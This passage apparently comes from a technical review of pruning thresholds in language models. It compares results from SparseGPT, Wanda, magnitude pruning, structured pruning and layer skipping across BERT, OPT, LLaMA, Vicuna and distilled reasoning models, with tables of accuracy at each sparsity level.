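With SparseGPT, larger models generally lost less performance, and the two largest lost none. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that larger models have more spare weights, but did not test this. On OPT-175B, magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% of the weights before perplexity rose significantly, while SparseGPT could remove about 60%. The difference between the methods was much smaller on BLOOM-176B, a model of about the same size, where the figures were 30% and 50%.

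Sun and colleagues found the same effect of size in the LLaMA models. When they removed half of the weights with Wanda, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 54.2% for LLaMA-7B, but only from 67.0% to 66.7% for LLaMA-65B. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a 50% cut is past the threshold for LLaMA-7B but not for LLaMA-65B.

### Essential sparsity in BERT and OPT

In their study of essential sparsity, Jaiswal and colleagues could retrain their models because the largest language model in their main experiments had 1.3 billion weights. They pruned two sizes of BERT, three OPT models and several vision transformers. Depending on the task, they could remove roughly 30% to 50% of the weights without a significant drop in performance. In BERT, removing the smallest 21.5% of the weights, most of which were in the feed-forward blocks, did not lower the score on any task tested.

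Larger models did not always have higher thresholds. On RTE, performance dropped sharply at about 60% sparsity in BERT and at about 40% in OPT-1.3B, which has about ten times as many weights. But the two differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size. BERT also tolerated more pruning than OPT-125M, which is about the same size, so something other than size must matter.

Jaiswal and colleagues also compared the one-shot masks with masks from a full lottery ticket search, at sparsities from 10% to 40%. They report a cosine similarity of over 98% in one part of the paper and over 96% in another. For two equally sparse masks, cosine similarity is the share of kept weights they have in common, so random masks would score 90% at 10% sparsity and 60% at 40%. A similarity of 96% at 40% sparsity is far above chance and means that the masks disagree on only 6% of the weights they remove.

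Below 50% sparsity, the two kinds of mask also gave about the same performance, so searching for a ticket brought no benefit. At higher sparsities, the masks became less alike and the tickets did better. This fits what Chen and colleagues found in BERT at 70% sparsity.

To see how pretraining affects the threshold, Jaiswal and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch for 50,000 steps each, using different shares of a collection of books, from 60% to 100%. The number of zero weights stayed low and then rose abruptly, after 22,000 to 25,000 steps for the three largest datasets and about 40,000 for the other two. The models trained on more data ended up with more zero weights and scored higher on MNLI at every sparsity. But more data also improved the unpruned models on other tasks, so a higher score at a given sparsity does not by itself show that the threshold moved. The largest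 dataset was also less than twice the size of the smallest.

### Facts disappear before fluency

Perplexity can stay almost the same while a pruned model gets much worse at a task. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) pruned Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, without retraining. Perplexity hardly changed until sparsity reached 45% to 60%. On FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, the pruned models' scores stayed within the study's tolerance of a 5% drop from the full model only up to 20% to 25% sparsity, and then collapsed.

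Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide such a loss, much as the average scores on MNLI did. Suppose one token in 50 depends on a memorized fact, and pruning lowers the model's probability for the right token from 50% to 5% in those places. The average log loss rises by ln(10)/50, or 0.046, so perplexity rises by less than 5%, although the model has lost most of its ability to recall those facts.

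The threshold differed on other tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering more than 50 subjects, the models kept their accuracy until sparsity reached 20% to 40%, then declined more gradually. When Jaiswal and colleagues supplied documents that contained the answers, the 7-billion-weight model kept its accuracy up to about 40% sparsity and the 13-billion-weight model up to about 50%. The pruned models also summarized news articles well, though less well when the articles were long. In open conversation, where GPT-4 graded the replies, the threshold was about 25%, and the pruned models used fewer distinct words. Pruning seems to damage stored knowledge at lower sparsity than it damages the ability to use information in the prompt.

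Pruning a large model seems to work better than using a smaller one only at larger sizes. Vicuna-13B with 46% of its weights removed is as large as Vicuna-7B, which scored 46.7% on MMLU. The pruned model scored 46.3% with SparseGPT, 45.3% with Wanda and 31.7% with magnitude pruning. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, LLaMA-13B with half its weights removed also did slightly worse than the unpruned LLaMA-7B (59.3% against 60.0%), but LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed did better than the unpruned LLaMA-30B (66.7% against 65.4%).

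### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, applied SparseGPT to two of them, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large R1 model. They did not retrain the pruned models. They tested them on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), FOLIO (logical deduction), Temporal Sequences (working out when someone was free) and MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). For the larger model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the scores were:

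| Weights removed | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 81.3 | 99.6 | 21.7 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 0.9 |

(The MuSiQue score measures overlap with the correct answer.)

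Zhang and colleagues place the collapse at 30% to 40% sparsity on MuSiQue, 40% to 50% on AIME, and 60% to 70% on the other two tests. This order fits the finding from Vicuna that pruned models lose stored facts first. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in score could be noise, but the fall from 17 solved problems to 8 is too large for that. The AIME score at 50% sparsity averaged 23.3 over three runs.

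The second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, also lost nearly half of its AIME score between 40% and 50% sparsity and solved no problems at 60%. On one logic question, with 70% of its weights removed, the model repeated a group of sentences about whether Beethoven was a conductor. At 80%, it wrote "The conclusion is true" repeatedly until it reached the length limit. Such output may contain no answer, which would explain why the Llama model's score on Temporal Sequences fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

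Pruning can also increase the total computation a reasoning model uses. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) cites work in which ordinary pruning made the reasoning worse and longer. A model that needs 30% less computation per token but writes 50% more tokens uses 5% more computation in total.

Retraining does not always rescue reasoning when the cuts are structured. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, compared two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one that they had trained to write out its reasoning. They removed 20%, 40% or 60% of each, either as whole layers or by making every layer narrower, and then retrained it on the data that had given it its particular skills. The average losses, as a share of the intact model's score, were:

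| Tests | Model | Unit removed | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Instruction-following | Layers | 10% | 25% | 41% |
| Multiple choice | Instruction-following | Width | 13% | 31% | 44% |
| Mostly generated answers | Instruction-following | Layers | 23% | 56% | 76% |
| Mostly generated answers | Instruction-following | Width | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | Layers | 44% | 85% | 94% |
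| Reasoning | Reasoning | Width | 50% | 78% | 95% |

Guessing partly explains why multiple-choice scores fall much less than the others. On those seven tests, random guessing gives about 36% on average and the intact model scored 74%, so a pruned model can hardly lose more than half of its score. Measured as a share of the margin over guessing, the losses from removing layers are about 20%, 48% and 79% at the three pruning levels, close to the losses on generated answers. The reasoning tests still show the largest losses at the two lighter levels, but Ding and colleagues ran them only on the reasoning model, so the difference could come from the model as well as from the tests. That model was also weak before pruning, scoring 20% on AIME.

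The sample text used for pruning also affects how well a model performs afterward. Wanda, SparseGPT and most structured methods need this text to estimate how large a layer's inputs are. Ding and colleagues found that, at a 20% cut, sampling and retraining on general web text or simple instructions kept performance on easy tests but brought it close to zero on hard ones. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) reports that text written by the reasoning model itself was the best sample for pruning it.

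### Choosing an answer and writing one

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, evaluated Mistral-7B on five multiple-choice tests and five that required written answers. Removing eight attention layers, which hold less than 5% of the weights, left the multiple-choice average almost unchanged (69.3 before and 69.8 after) but lowered the written-answer average from 22.3 to 13.2. Removing eight feed-forward layers instead, a fifth of the weights, lowered the multiple-choice average to 64.3 and the written-answer average to 0.8. Guessing cannot explain this contrast, because the multiple-choice average did not fall when the attention layers were removed.

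He and colleagues trace the difference to the last step of the computation, the softmax function. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The researchers switched off one layer of Qwen2.5-7B at a time and compared it with the intact model. The activations stayed similar except at the first and last layers, and the scores were more similar still, but the probabilities often changed a lot.

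For example, suppose the right token has a score of 10, a wrong one has a score of 8, and no other token matters. Their probabilities are then 88% and 12%. If pruning changes the scores to 9.5 and 8.5, the right token still has the higher score, so the model gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question. But the probabilities are now 73% and 27%, so a model that samples its next token picks the wrong one more than twice as often as before pruning.

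A written answer also consists of many such choices, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. If a solution takes 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, an error rate of one in 1,000 per step gives a success rate of 61%, and three in 1,000 gives 22%. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so these numbers only illustrate how a small loss per step can become a large drop on long problems. He and colleagues also pruned individual weights with Wanda, and accuracy again fell much more on GSM8K than on the multiple-choice test HellaSwag.

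### Combining two kinds of compression

Han, Hu and Shen (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression*, tried to raise the threshold by spreading the cuts. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B with structured pruning and then trained small routers that let some tokens skip some of the layers. Their sparsity is the share of computation saved, not the share of weights removed. If pruning saves a share s_p and skipping saves a share s_t of what remains, the total is

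S = 1 − (1 − s_p)(1 − s_t).

Two kinds of cut, each of about 16%, save 30% in total. If the damage grew with the square of each cut, together they would do about 60% as much harm as a single cut of 30%.

On multiple-choice tests, pruning or skipping alone kept 90% of the original score up to about 20% sparsity, and the combination kept it up to about 30%. At 50% sparsity, an almost equal split between the two kept 75% of the score, compared with 71% for pruning alone and 67% for skipping alone. The gain was limited because the methods interfered with each other. A model that had lost 10% of its weights was more sensitive to skipping than the intact model. When performance was measured by perplexity, Han and colleagues found that the combination got worse within the first 10% of sparsity and then declined in a roughly straight line.

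### The thresholds side by side

The tolerance in the table is the loss that counts as staying below the threshold:

| Study | Model | Unit removed and method | Retraining | Test | Tolerance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaiswal and colleagues | BERT | Weights, magnitude | On the task | RTE | 1% | about 60% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | OPT-1.3B | Weights, magnitude | On the task | RTE | 1% | about 40% |
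| Frantar and Alistarh | OPT-175B | Weights, magnitude | None | Perplexity | Not fixed | about 10% |
| Frantar and Alistarh | OPT-175B | Weights, SparseGPT | None | Perplexity | Not fixed | about 60% |
| *Compressing LLMs* | Vicuna-7B and 13B | Weights, three methods | None | Facts from memory | 5% | 20–25% |
| *Compressing LLMs* | Vicuna-7B | Weights, three methods | None | Facts from documents | 5% | about 40% |
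| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Weights, SparseGPT | None | MuSiQue | Collapse | 30–40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Weights, SparseGPT | None | AIME 2024 | Collapse | 40–50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Weights, SparseGPT | None | FOLIO, Temporal Sequences | Collapse | 60–70% |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | Layers, four methods | On its own training data | Five reasoning tests | 10% | below 20% |
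| He and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Attention layers | None reported | Five generation tests | 10% | below 5% of weights |
| Han and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Computation, one method | Trained routers for skipping | Multiple choice | 10% | about 20% |
| Han and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Computation, two methods | Trained routers | Multiple choice | 10% | about 30% |

Rows from the same study are mostly safe to compare, but many comparisons across studies are not. The two BERT and OPT-1.3B rows show results after fine-tuning and the OPT-175B rows do not, so the 60% in both is a coincidence. The reasoning model's collapse points allow much larger losses than the other rows. With a 10% tolerance, the same scores put its threshold between 30% and 40% on AIME and at about 50% on FOLIO, and leave it unchanged on MuSiQue and Temporal Sequences. The last two rows give shares of computation, which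 need not equal shares of weights.

### What moves the threshold

The task has the clearest effect on the threshold, because Zhang and colleagues varied the task while keeping the model and pruning method the same. The threshold ranged from below 40% on MuSiQue to above 60% on Temporal Sequences.

The threshold also depends heavily on whether single weights or whole layers are removed. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B, still scored 41.1 on AIME after a variant of SparseGPT had removed 30% of its single weights, compared with 42.2 before. The reasoning model of Ding and colleagues, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 20 to about 3 or less when they removed only 20% of it in whole layers, even though they retrained it. The two models learned to reason from different data, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is large. Removing half of the single weights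 from R1-Distill-Llama-8B cut its AIME score to 6.7, so removing single weights instead of layers only raises the threshold.

Retraining also moves the threshold, as the results on LLaMA-2-7B showed. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the pruning method, because SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights and so achieves part of what retraining does.

Within a family, larger models usually tolerate more pruning, at least with methods that take the inputs into account. Magnitude pruning ruined OPT models of every size, but in LLaMA it did less damage to larger models, with a loss of 13 points at 7 billion weights and 4 points at 65 billion.

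### Whether newer models tolerate less pruning

A newer model might be harder to prune if training on more text leaves it with fewer spare weights. A comparison of OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B supports this. The two are about the same size, but LLaMA-7B is newer and was trained on several times as much text. At 50% sparsity, perplexity rose by 6% in OPT-6.7B and by 28% in LLaMA-7B (from 5.68 to 7.26). The OPT-6.7B result comes from SparseGPT and the LLaMA-7B result from Wanda, but the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy on LLaMA-7B, so the method probably explains little of the difference.

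LLaMA-2 does not continue the trend. With half of their weights removed by Wanda, LLaMA-7B lost 5.8 points of accuracy and LLaMA-2-7B lost 3.5. The 13-billion-weight versions lost 3.3 and 2.2 points, respectively. Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment with BERT also goes against the trend, since more data went with more zero weights, but their models were tiny and trained only briefly.

Researchers have tested recent reasoning models on harder tasks than earlier models, so the low thresholds of these models don't by themselves show that pruning has become harder. R1-Distill-Llama-70B loses more than half of its AIME score at 50% sparsity but only 3 points on Temporal Sequences. Nobody tested OPT-175B on AIME, and it would probably have solved almost none of the problems even unpruned. A fair test would prune old and new models of the same size with the same method and measure both on tasks that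 both can do. The comparison of LLaMA and LLaMA-2 comes closest, and the newer models lost less. Outside researchers can run such tests only on models whose weights are public, which excludes the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
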